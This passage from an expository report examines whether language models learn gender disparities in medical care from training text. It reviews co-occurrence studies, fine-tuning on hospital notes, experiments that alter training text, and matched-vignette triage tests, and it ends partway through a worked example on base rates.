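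Papers about treatment gaps may also be rare. Veenhuizen and O'Malley found 551 papers on health professionals' opportunities and 41 on patients' treatment, a ratio of about 13 to 1. This suggests that most of the medical journal text about gender in a language model's training data will be about health professionals' careers.

The ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance, because the count is incomplete. The search terms included "sexism" and "gender equity", which suit papers about careers, but not "sex differences", which appears in the titles of most large studies of intensive care. Veenhuizen and O'Malley also excluded reviews and experiments with invented patients. Even so, a few hundred papers on treatment gaps would be very few compared with the 8.7 million titles and abstracts that Rios and colleagues collected for the 2010s alone.

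Most of those millions of papers are not about gender, so it is less reassuring that journals criticise disparities. A report on a new heart procedure may describe which patients had it without commenting on who did not. If fewer women than equally ill men had it, the paper conveys the disparity without criticising it. But many papers omit patients' sex or give only a percentage, so the link between an individual woman and a missing treatment is usually weak.

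Clinical notes link a patient's sex to clinical decisions much more directly than journals and textbooks do. When a doctor mistakes a woman's heart disease for anxiety, the note records her sex, her symptom and the decision to send her home. It usually doesn't mark that decision as an error, so a model trained to continue such notes would not learn from them that it was one.

Hospitals keep clinical notes confidential, though, so few appear in the public text that makes up most of developers' training data. The Boston notes that Markowitz analysed come from the MIMIC-III database, which researchers can use only if they agree not to share the data publicly. It covers critical care at a single hospital, so its patients and doctors may not resemble those elsewhere. Many research models have been trained on it because large collections of notes are scarce.

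The argument that medical text carries gender disparities into language models is therefore more plausible for a model that a hospital fine-tunes on its own notes than for a general-purpose model trained mainly on journals and websites. Researchers can test this by altering the training notes.

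## Tracing links between disease and gender from training text into models

A pattern in medical text can affect a model's advice only if the model learns it. Researchers can check whether it has by comparing the model with its training text, but most developers keep that text secret. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) therefore used The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text that includes scientific papers, some of them medical, as well as books, websites and code. Two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile.

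### Turning words into rankings

Chen and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. Two doctors drew up keywords for 89 diseases, three gender groups (male, female and non-binary) and six groups by race or ethnicity.
2. A program counted how often a gender word appeared near a disease word, in windows of 50 to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). The size of the window did not affect which group came first.
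3. The researchers ranked the gender groups for each disease by these counts.
4. They put every combination of disease and group into ten template sentences, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]". They averaged each model's logits for these sentences and ranked the groups again, this time by how likely the model made the sentences.
5. They compared the two rankings with each other and with US prevalence. Consistent national figures existed for only 15 of the 89 diseases, and only for men and women.

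For the comparisons they used Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how far two rankings agree on the order of each pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. For example, the counts for a disease might rank men first, women second and non-binary people third, while a model ranks women first, men second and non-binary people third. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Averaging tau over diseases gives one score per model.

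### What matched and what did not

Male words had the highest counts for 59 of the 89 diseases. The models trained on The Pile mostly agreed better with these counts than with US prevalence, where their average tau was near zero at every size. This suggests a link from text to model. But if the models learned by repetition, agreement with the counts should have been higher in larger models and for diseases that The Pile mentions often. Instead, it was lower in larger models and no higher for the frequently mentioned diseases. Larger models might depart from raw counts because they capture more of what the sentences mean, but then their agreement with real prevalence should have improved, and it did not.

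The counts were closer to reality than the models. The table compares men's share of the gendered mentions of six diseases with the share of US cases men would have if there were equal numbers of men and women.

| Disease | Men's share of mentions in The Pile | Men's share of US cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 53.5% | 31.3% |
| Asthma | 50.6% | 36.4% |
| Mental illness | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| Hypertension | 50.4% | 50.8% |
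| Covid-19 | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Heart attack | 56.3% | 65.6% |

Men's share of mentions was between 48% and 56% for all of the 15 diseases except Covid-19, so the text understates the real gender differences in cases. Still, the gender mentioned more often was also the one with more cases for 11 of the 15 diseases. The other four (bronchitis, asthma, mental illness and perforated ulcer) are all more common in women. A model that chose the correct gender for 11 diseases would have a tau of 0.47, which no model in the study reached.

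The US figures come from a survey in which people report their own diagnoses, so they leave out cases that doctors missed.

### How little tau can register

With three gender groups, tau for a single disease can be only 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. Non-binary words were the rarest in The Pile, and a model that also ranks them last gets two of the three pairs right without using any information about the disease. It scores at least 0.33, and 0.67 on average if it orders men and women at random. The comparison with US prevalence covers only men and women, so each disease scores either 1 or −1, and random guessing averages 0. The models' better agreement with the text than with US prevalence may therefore come partly from including a third group that is easy to rank.

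The average can also hide a model that makes no distinction between diseases. Men have the higher US rate for 9 of the 15 diseases, so a model that always puts men first scores 0.20, and one that always puts women first scores −0.20. Mistral 7B put men first for all 89 diseases in French sentences and women first for all 89 in Chinese sentences. It is unlikely to have learned opposite disease patterns from the two languages. The scores probably reflect which gender word fits the sentence more easily, because the method does not adjust for how probable each word is in general.

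The counts also ignore meaning, so a mention of a male doctor or a patient's husband adds to the male count. Chen and colleagues tried software that distinguishes between uses of a word, such as "white" in "white blood cells", but it was too slow for a collection of this size.

Even a perfect measure of these links would provide little information about treatment. A model that associates heart attacks with men might be slower to suggest one in a woman, but the scores do not measure whether it would recommend fewer procedures for her once the diagnosis was certain. The disparities in knee replacement and liver transplantation arose at this later stage, after diagnosis.

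### A general tilt or a specific link

Male words are common in English, so they can outnumber female words near mentions of a disease that has no special connection with men. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than expected by chance. Suppose 12% of all text windows contain a male word and 10% contain a female word. Among 1,000 windows that mention a disease, 150 contain a male word and 140 a female one. The counts expected by chance are 120 and 100, so the disease appears near male words 1.25 times as often as expected and near female words 1.4 times as often. By this measure the disease is more strongly associated with women, even though male words have the higher raw count.

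Yahia and colleagues applied this measure to pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other doesn't, such as one that calls the people of a country lazy and one that calls them diligent. They tested Pythia and OLMo 2, another family of models with public training text. Before training, the models' preferences were unrelated to the text. From the 2,000th training step onwards, the models consistently preferred a stereotype more when the text linked its words more strongly. The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its stereotypes in the first 7% of pre-training.

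This is good evidence that models pick up associations from co-occurrence, but the sentences were about nationality, race, jobs and similar subjects rather than disease. Chance also affects the associations a model learns, so a single model's link between one disease and one gender could be partly luck. Among ten models trained on the same text from different random starting points, overall stereotype scores barely differed, but scores for one category, physical appearance, spanned 19 percentage points.

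*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, found that models favoured masculine forms overall, as their training data did, but did not reproduce the data's gender associations for individual terms.

### What later training changes

Chen and colleagues also tested models whose training text is not public. None had a tau above 0.35 against US prevalence, for gender or for race. They compared Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, with four models built from it by further training. These are the results in English:

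| Model | Men first (of 89 diseases) | Women first | Tau against US prevalence | Correct (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 53 | −0.60 | 3 |
| Chat version, trained on human ratings | 19 | 70 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Tulu 2, trained on example conversations | 22 | 67 | −0.33 | 5 |
| Tulu 2, also trained on preferred answers | 10 | 79 | −0.20 | 6 |
| Meditron, further pre-trained on medical text | 16 | 73 | −0.20 | 6 |

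All four models moved towards women. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither post-training nor medical text brought the models closer to real prevalence. That is too strong for gender, since the chat version got 10 diseases right, up from 3. But guessing by coin flip would get 10 or more right about 15% of the time, so the improvement is not evidence that the model learned any epidemiology. Meditron got 6 right, the same number a model would get by always putting women first.

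By contrast, Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed stereotyped preferences only slightly and in different directions. The two results are compatible because, when a model gives "male" and "female" sentences almost equal probability, a tiny change in its logits can reverse the ranking for dozens of diseases. Cross-Care would count each reversal in full, however small the change.

Later models still know population figures poorly. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models against ten large US datasets, several of them health surveys. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than a naive guess, and 100 meant its answers were indistinguishable from the real figures. On a subset of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat the open models but did no better than a rule that gives every group the national average, which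 scored 46. Stronger models have since replaced both. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models answered a depression questionnaire as simulated members of the public. On a 24-point scale, their scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that could be checked against national data.

### Web text with little medicine in it

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that shares several researchers with Cross-Care, examined mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama. This collection of 1.2 trillion tokens was built to resemble the training text of Meta's first LLaMA model. In windows of 100 words, 43% of disease mentions came with a gender word and 8% with a word for race. Of the gendered mentions, 56.4% were male and 43.6% female. Compared with their share of real patients, women were mentioned too often near HIV and too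 rarely near rheumatoid arthritis.

RedPajama has no separate collection of medical journals or clinical notes. Gender words appeared with diseases most often in books (64%) and Wikipedia (62%), and rarely in arXiv papers (4.5%), which are mostly about physics, mathematics and computing. A model trained on RedPajama would therefore get much of its information about disease and gender from writing for general readers.

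Hansen and colleagues also compared the counts with patients that GPT-4 had invented for Zack and colleagues, but only by race. The text slightly over-represented Asian people near hepatitis B, while GPT-4 over-represented them massively. For tuberculosis, the text under-represented Hispanic people, but GPT-4 over-represented them. Hansen and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether frequency in the text determines the output. They suggest that a model might link race to illness through poverty, which word counts would miss. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so the mismatch may partly reflect differences between that text and the text Hansen and colleagues counted.

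### One model before and after hospital notes

*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studied a model trained on text more relevant to unequal care. The researchers took SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database. Models of this type predict a hidden word in a sentence. The researchers hid the word indicating the patient's gender in sentences about eight topics and measured the probability the model gave to male and female words. They adjusted for each word's general probability, which Cross-Care did not do.

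Before further training on the notes, the model's male and female scores differed significantly for two topics, heart disease and mental illness, and both leaned female. Afterwards they differed significantly for seven, all leaning male. This change within one model is better evidence that it learned from medical text than a match between counts and scores is.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model absorbed the gender balance of the notes. Their example is hypertension, which is about equally common in American men and women, although 55.8% of the hospital's patients with it were men. But men were 56.1% of the patients in the study's main group, so the notes did not link hypertension to men in particular. The model seems to have learned mainly that this hospital's patients are mostly men, because it moved from female to male even for mental illness, where 51.6% of the patients were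 women.

A general gender bias of this kind can still matter for clinical predictions. Zhang and colleagues used the model to predict 57 outcomes, mostly diagnoses. For 13 of them, it identified significantly different proportions of affected men and women, and in 8 of those 13 it identified a larger proportion of the men. After training designed to remove gender from the model's representations, the proportions still differed significantly for 9 outcomes.

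*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar model trained on notes from the same database. Of 32 significant associations between patient groups and words such as "agitated" or "refused", 21 contradicted the word rates in the notes, which Soetan takes to mean that the model generated most of its bias itself. The evidence for this is weak. Soetan compared the notes by race but not by gender. All the published rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests that they are based on zero to eight occurrences of each word. ClinicalBERT was also trained on other text before the notes, so an association that contradicts the notes could have come from that text.

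### Finding the patient's gender inside a model

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied how a model represents gender rather than where it learned that representation. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an earlier relative of OLMo 2, to describe typical patients. In its descriptions, 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis were women, compared with about 76% in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

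A low temperature would explain only part of this exaggeration. At the temperature of 0.7 that Ahsan and colleagues used, 76% would become about 84%, and 64% would become about 69%. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about psychiatric cases, which models assigned almost entirely to women although the real ratio of women to men is at most about two to one.

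To find where OLMo represents gender, Ahsan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal calculation from one run into another. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the numbers one layer computed for the last word. Then they inserted those numbers at the name of the disease while the model processed a request for a patient description. In a middle layer, with the numbers at least doubled, this made every patient male and left the rest of the description largely intact. Numbers copied from "prostate cancer" had the same effect and also turned "she" into "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing. OLMo therefore seems to have one general representation of gender, which the name of a disease can activate.

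The representation also affected a clinical judgment. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and inserted either the male or the female representation. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female representation than with the male one. Stating the gender explicitly produced almost the same gap. The difference, like the higher rate of depression diagnoses in women, may partly reflect a real disparity in risk.

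Yahia and colleagues used the same technique to compare models before and after post-training. Numbers copied from one version restored a stereotyped preference in the other version about as well as that version's own numbers did. This fits Hafner's concern that developers can change a model's answers without removing the underlying associations.

### What each side can claim

Some evidence suggests that models pick up gender skews from their training text. SciBERT changed after training on hospital notes, and models' stereotypes track their text from early in training. Other findings leave the source of the skews uncertain. Larger models followed The Pile less closely, and medical text did not have a consistent effect, since hospital notes moved SciBERT towards men while further pre-training on medical text moved Llama 2 towards women.

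Both readings are reasonable because they answer different questions. The evidence that training text shapes a model's associations is now strong, but the evidence that medical text in particular supplies the links between disease and gender is much weaker. None of these studies traced a difference in treatment from the text into a model.

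## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can test whether a pattern in medical text causes a pattern in a model by training the same model on two copies of the text, one unchanged and one with a single feature altered. Any difference between the two models' answers comes from the alteration or from chance, and repeating the training several times shows how much chance contributes. This method gives stronger evidence than comparing a model with its training text, as Chen and colleagues did with The Pile. Zhang and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by testing one model before and after it trained on hospital notes, but those notes differed from its earlier training text in vocabulary and subject as well as in gender balance.

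A direct test of whether models learn these disparities from medical text would alter the treatment decisions in that text. Researchers could take notes about equally ill men and women, rewrite some so that doctors offered the women surgery less often, fine-tune a copy of the model on each version, and ask both copies about new patients. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a modern model on deliberately skewed medical text and measures its recommendations. Existing experiments changed pronouns, the weight given to different trials, the wording of notes, or the mention of a patient's sex.

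### Neutral pronouns for doctors and nurses

Schaefer and Roberts changed the pronouns that medical abstracts use for people at work. Their method has four steps:

1. A program finds every gendered pronoun, such as "he", "her" or "himself".
2. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, identifies whom the pronoun refers to. It was right 98.8% of the time in a check against human annotators.
3. The same model sorts these people into patients and trial participants, named individuals, occupations, authors, animals and others. In a test it recognised 94 of 97 occupations and wrongly added one. A nurse who takes part in a trial counts as a participant.
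4. If the pronoun refers to an occupation, a program replaces it with "they", "them" or "their". A surgeon's "his time" becomes "their time", but a doctor mentioned by name keeps "his".

They ran this on 379,000 abstracts from 1965 to 1980, and it changed 1,400 of them (0.4%). They then trained two copies of BERT, an older and much smaller model that predicts hidden words, one on the original abstracts and one on the altered ones. To test the models, they had each one fill in a hidden pronoun in 50 sentences from later abstracts, ten each for "physician", "surgeon", "doctor", "practitioner" and "nurse".

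| Model | Medical text it trained on | Chose "they", "them" or "their" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | None added | 40% |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts, unaltered | 20% |
| 1965BERT | 1965–1980 abstracts, unaltered | 4% |
| MOBERT | 1965–1980 abstracts, altered | 70% |

Training on the unaltered abstracts cut BERT's use of neutral pronouns from 40% to 4%, which is good evidence that medical text can pass gendered pronoun use to a model. Altering only 0.4% of the abstracts could have such a large effect because a model learns which pronoun goes with "physician" only from sentences that use a pronoun for a physician, and the other abstracts had little bearing on this. A skew in a few passages, or a small correction, could therefore matter.

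MOBERT chose a neutral pronoun in all the sentences about physicians and surgeons, 70% of those about doctors, 60% about practitioners and 30% about nurses. Schaefer and Roberts attribute these differences to how often each word appeared in the passages they changed, from 298 times for "physician" to 64 for "nurse". Frequency doesn't explain the gap between nurses and practitioners, since "practitioner" appeared only 68 times. BERT may have kept a link between "nurse" and "she" from its earlier training, but the gap could also be chance, since it is only three sentences out of ten per word.

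Schaefer and Roberts deliberately kept patients' pronouns, so their method leaves most of the gendered language in abstracts unchanged. In a random sample of 500 gendered pronouns, 323 referred to patients or trial participants and 24 to an occupation. The test is also very similar to the training, since MOBERT was trained to use "they" for physicians and then tested on its choice of pronoun for physicians. The experiment shows that changing the training text can change a model's wording. Schaefer and Roberts did not ask either model for a diagnosis or a treatment, so their results don't show whether the change would affect clinical advice.

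### Giving more weight to trials with women

Agmon and colleagues kept gender in the text but changed how much each trial counted. When training their word embeddings, they left out abstracts of trials with no women. They used the others once if the trial enrolled 1 to 10 women, ten times for 11 to 100, and twenty times for more than 100. For comparison, they trained another set of embeddings using every abstract once.

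They then fed both sets into programs that made predictions about real patients. They scored two of the three tasks by AUROC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction about women | Each abstract once | Weighted by women enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two diseases tend to occur together (AUROC) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
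| Whether a patient will return to intensive care or die within 30 days (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Length of hospital stay (average error in days) | 4.66 | 4.59 |

On the disease pairs, the share of correct answers rose from 73.7% to 77.6%. Predictions of the length of hospital stays improved by less than two hours. Predictions for men also improved, but by less.

The gains are real but may have little to do with a shortage of women. One of the largest was for lupus, where the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.80, although women were already 88% of trial participants and 83% of patients. For chronic heart failure, where women were 27% of participants and 44% of patients, the rise from 0.80 to 0.84 was not statistically significant. The weighting also favours large trials. A trial with 1,000 patients, 150 of them women, counts twenty times, while a trial of 80 women and no men counts ten times. Large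 trials tend to be more reliable, so giving them more weight could improve predictions for everyone. Weighting abstracts by the total number of patients would have been a useful comparison.

The method did not carry over to BERT, according to Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*. They instead relied on the fact that more women have joined trials over time. Their model, TeDi-BERT, learns to predict hidden words while a second program tries to tell from its embeddings whether an abstract dates from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018. Training rewards TeDi-BERT when the second program fails, so its embeddings of older abstracts come to resemble those of newer ones. It could cheat by giving every abstract the same embedding, so a third term penalises it for drifting too far from an ordinary BERT trained on the same abstracts.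 In effect, training minimises:

0.4 × (error on hidden words) − 0.3 × (second program's error on dates) + 0.3 × (distance from the ordinary model)

TeDi-BERT raised the AUROC for predicting a return to intensive care from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men. It also reduced the error in predicted length of hospital stay by 0.06 days for both. Predictions improved equally for women and men, so the gap between them stayed the same. The gains may have come from newer abstracts being more useful for prediction, for reasons unrelated to who took part in the trials.

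### Notes about children with anxiety

Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, fine-tuned models on real clinical notes to predict from a child's earlier notes whether the child would be diagnosed with anxiety. They trained a separate model for each of five ages between 5 and 15, and matched every diagnosed child with an undiagnosed child of the same age and sex. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models missed 45% of the girls with anxiety and 36% of the boys.

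Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average. Boys and girls also tended to attend different clinics. At age 5, girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while boys' notes often came from specialists such as neurologists. Differences in where children went for care and in how each clinic writes its notes could make anxiety easier to predict in boys, even if no doctor judged a girl unfairly.

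Note length is unlikely to explain the gap in missed diagnoses between boys and girls. The models could use at most 1,000 tokens per child, so they received about the same amount of text for both. At age 15, boys' notes were only 27 words longer than girls', yet the gap was 13 percentage points, as wide as at any age.

Ive and colleagues retrained the models on altered notes and tested them on unaltered ones. One alteration deleted the least informative fifth of the sentences, judged by whether their words were frequent in one child's notes but rare in others. Another replaced names with labels such as "person1" and made pronouns neutral. As a check, they also deleted a fifth of the sentences at random. These are the averages across the five ages:

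| Training notes | Girls missed | Boys missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 36% | 9.2 |
| Least informative sentences deleted | 42% | 36% | 6.4 |
| Random sentences deleted | 48% | 38% | 9.8 |
| Names and pronouns neutral | 54% | 43% | 10.4 |
| Least informative sentences deleted, names and pronouns neutral | 49% | 42% | 7.0 |

In Ive and colleagues' study, deleting uninformative sentences reduced the gap the most, by 27%. Neutral wording alone widened it slightly and led the models to miss more anxious children of both sexes, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Cincinnati Children's announcement of the published study, *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (2026), credits the two changes together for the improvement. A developer who read only the announcement might neutralise the pronouns and expect an improvement.

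Even the 27% is uncertain. Deleting uninformative sentences narrowed the gap at ages 5, 8 and 15 but widened it at age 10, from 8 points to 14, and slightly at age 12. Each test group contained only a few hundred anxious children, so chance could account for much of this variation. Training each version several times would have helped to show whether it did.

### A modern model trained on nurses' decisions

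The experiment that comes closest to testing the transmission argument uses emergency department records. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to reproduce nurses' ratings of how urgently each patient needed care from the patient's record. They used about 72,000 records from Bordeaux and, separately, 38,000 from Boston. They then gave the model new records in two versions that differed only in the patient's sex.

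The model was more likely to rate the female version as less urgent, by a net 1.1 percentage points in Bordeaux (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3) and 2.2 in Boston (1.7 to 2.7). Changing the sex altered the rating in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs and 28.2% of the Boston pairs, but most of these changes went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Two comparisons suggest that the model learned this skew from the hospital records. A much smaller model trained only on Bordeaux records had a similar skew, so general web text is not needed to produce one. The skew also depended on the nurse's sex, which was included in each record. The model rated patients as less urgent when they were described as women, but its ratings hardly differed by the patient's sex if the nurse was male. There is no obvious reason why a bias from elsewhere in the model's training would depend on the nurse's sex. But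 male nurses handled only about a fifth of these records, so the results for them are less precise.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues then rewrote the Boston records in gender-neutral language, deleted the field for sex, and trained the model again. The original model had rated men as more urgent than women by an average of 0.033 on the urgency scale. After the change, the difference was 0.0005, and the model agreed with the nurses about as well as before (a score of 0.627 against 0.603, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the new model still had the patients' symptoms and vital signs, this suggests that the gap came from references to sex rather than from differences in the patients' recorded condition.

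This is the best evidence that a modern model can learn from clinical records a difference in how staff rate men and women. It is weaker evidence that the difference is unfair. A nurse can see that a patient is pale or struggling to speak even if the record doesn't mention it. If men more often looked worse than their records suggested, a model would learn to rate men as more urgent even though every nurse had judged correctly. The effect is also small. The average difference in Bordeaux was about 0.01 on the five-level scale, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient.

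Clinical training can make a model less sensitive to irrelevant details. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 117,000 invented cases involving children, paired with urgency ratings from nurses. When they added a detail such as the family's insurance, housing or language to a new case, the fine-tuned model changed its rating 5.3% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the original model. They did not test the effect of the patient's sex. Training on many cases in which the symptoms determine the rating may teach a model to rely on the symptoms.

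### What deleting sex can cost

Making text gender-neutral can remove facts that patients need. If a sentence recommending 5 mg of zolpidem for women and 10 mg for men were neutralised, it would recommend both doses for "patients", and a model could not learn from it which dose applies to whom. Even changing only occupational pronouns can lose meaning. Schaefer and Roberts cite an abstract about a female surgeon's relationship with her partner, in which replacing "her" with "their" would obscure a point about the difficulties women face in surgery.

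Agmon and colleagues argued in 2022 that medical models should keep gender because it affects symptoms and how common diseases are. The TeDi-BERT study tested a method that strips gender from embeddings. The method reduced a simple program's accuracy at classifying words as masculine or feminine from 93% to 37%. The stripped model was also worse at predicting both hospital stays and returns to intensive care than the medical model that kept gender. This supports keeping gender, but Agmon and colleagues suspect that the method also damaged the words' other meanings, which could explain the worse predictions.

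Deleting the patient's sex worked better in emergency triage, partly because Guerra-Adames and colleagues had already excluded records with sex-specific conditions, such as those of the uterus or prostate, for which sex matters most. Deletion is also easier in triage because a nurse deciding who should be seen first has less need to know the patient's sex than a doctor choosing a dose or interpreting a troponin test.

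Developers can also delete sex from the question and leave the training text alone. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) removed the name, age and gender from emergency cases before giving them to Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model. Its ratings had differed between the male and female versions of 11.7% of cases, and this fell to 0.5%. A fall like this is nearly guaranteed, because the two versions become almost identical. More informatively, the model's agreement with the nurses' ratings fell by only 2.3%. This approach is easy to apply and reverse, but it works only where the model doesn't need the patient's sex and age, and other details, such as a patient's medicines, may still reveal her sex.

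### Deleting, rebalancing or adding evidence

Deleting patients' sex from the training text, rebalancing the examples and adding evidence about women solve different problems. In the earlier hospital example, doctors recommended surgery for 60% of 1,000 men and 45% of 1,000 equally ill women. Suppose that 60% was the right rate for both, and that a model learns the frequencies in the notes exactly.

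| Change to the notes | Men recommended surgery | Women recommended surgery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% |
| Include every woman's note twice | 60% | 45% |
| Delete sex | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Include every woman's note twice and delete sex | 50% | 50% |
| Correct the decisions about women | 60% | 60% |

Doubling the women's notes has no effect on its own, because it repeats the same unequal decisions. Deleting patients' sex from the notes removes the gap, but the model then recommends too little surgery for men as well as women. Doing both makes the shortfall worse. Both versions with sex deleted would look as fair as the corrected one in a test that compared only male and female rates.

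Rebalancing makes more sense when the training data include too few women for a model to predict their illnesses well, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the TeDi-BERT study, women were 44% of the patients used to train the prediction programs, and the researchers tried three ways of raising this to 50%. Discarding men at random made predictions worse for both sexes. Creating artificial female patients, either by blending similar real ones or with a neural network, improved predictions of who would return to intensive care. For length of stay, blending made predictions worse and the neural network made no significant difference. The researchers note that these methods were designed for much larger imbalances.

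Adding evidence about women has the strongest rationale of these approaches but has been tested least. Weighting trials by the number of women enrolled comes closest, but repeating an abstract twenty times can't add separate results for women that were never reported. Developers could test whether a model's advice improves after they add guidelines that give different doses or thresholds for women and men, or papers that explain why MELD 3.0 replaced the old score, but none of these experiments did.

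Correcting the decisions themselves would be the most complete remedy, but it would require knowing which women should have had surgery, which the notes often don't show.

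## Testing models with matched male and female patients

What a model learns from its training text affects patients only through its answers. Researchers can test those answers with matched vignettes, as they do with doctors. If medical text carries gender disparities into models, a model should give the male and female patients different advice, and the differences should usually run in the same direction as those found in clinical care.

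### Separating sex from chance

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different answers. Suppose a model reproduces the rates in the hospital notes, where doctors recommended surgery for 60% of men and 45% of equally ill women. If a researcher asks once about a man and once about a matching woman, the answers will differ 51% of the time (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45). Two requests about the same man will differ 48% of the time, so the 51% is not strong evidence of bias. Nearly all of it comes from chance, even though the model does have a gap of 15 percentage points.

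The share of pairs in which the answer changes is therefore a poor measure of bias. A better measure is the difference in recommendation rates between the male and female versions after running each many times. The two measures can differ widely, as they did for the model fine-tuned on Boston emergency records, where most of the changes in urgency ratings cancelled out.

The number of runs limits what a test can detect. With 30 runs of each version, chance can move a 15-point gap by about 25 points either way, so only very large gaps can be told apart from chance. Reliably detecting a gap of 2 points takes roughly 10,000 runs of each version. More runs also can't make up for too few cases, just as more doctors would not have made up for the Ontario knee experiment having only one man and one woman.

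### One headache, three models

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) reports the largest gaps. The patient describes two weeks of constant headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and seeing spots, which together suggest raised pressure inside the skull. The versions differ only in the last sentence, which gives the patient's age and sex. Wong gave each version 30 times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the kind of cheaper models that companies are likely to build into symptom checkers. The models had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

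| Sent to the emergency room | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All three models referred 25-year-old men more often than 25-year-old women, and none referred men more often at 65. At 38, only Gemini's gap was statistically significant. The gaps at 25 are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence is weaker for Gemini (p = 0.011) than for the other two models (p < 0.001).

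The low temperature of 0.3 probably made the gaps look larger. If referral were a single choice between two words, Claude's rates of 96.7% and 6.7% would correspond to about 73% and 31% at a temperature of 1, still a gap of about 42 points. This is only a rough guide, because the models also wrote a diagnosis, and an early difference in the diagnosis can affect everything written after it.

### A diagnosis that lowers the urgency

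The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe in men and women, at 7 to 9 out of 10, but their diagnoses differed. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure around the brain with no tumour or clot to explain it. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and most of the women affected are of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in all 30 runs for the 25-year-old woman and in 23 of 30 for the man. GPT-5.4-mini never mentioned a tumour or other mass for the young woman, but did in a third of its answers about the young man. Wong calls this diagnostic substitution, meaning that the patient's sex changes the likely diagnosis, which then changes the urgency.

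The explanation fits the disappearance of the gap at 65, when IIH is rare in both sexes, but it fits some of the other results less well. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 runs for the 38-year-old woman and still sent her to the emergency room every time. Gemini mentioned a possible mass for the 25-year-old woman in 26 of 30 runs, nearly as often as for the man (29), and never referred her. So a diagnosis of IIH does not by itself determine how urgently a model responds, and the models must also have learned something about how to handle such patients at different ages.

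### When a true base rate justifies less urgency

People who think sex differences in care mostly reflect biology could defend the models here. IIH is much more common in young women, so a young woman with these symptoms is less likely than a young man to have a tumour. Whether that justifies sending her home to book an appointment depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

Suppose that, in some region, 10 young women and 10 young men with these symptoms have a tumour or a clot, while 90 of the women and 10 of the men have IIH. Suppose also that a few weeks' delay causes lasting harm to 20% of the patients with a tumour or clot, and that doctors send anyone whose risk of such harm is above 5% to the emergency room. The figures are invented, apart from the nine-to-one ratio of women to men with IIH.

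| | Young woman | Young man |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tumour or clot | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of IIH | 90% | 50% |
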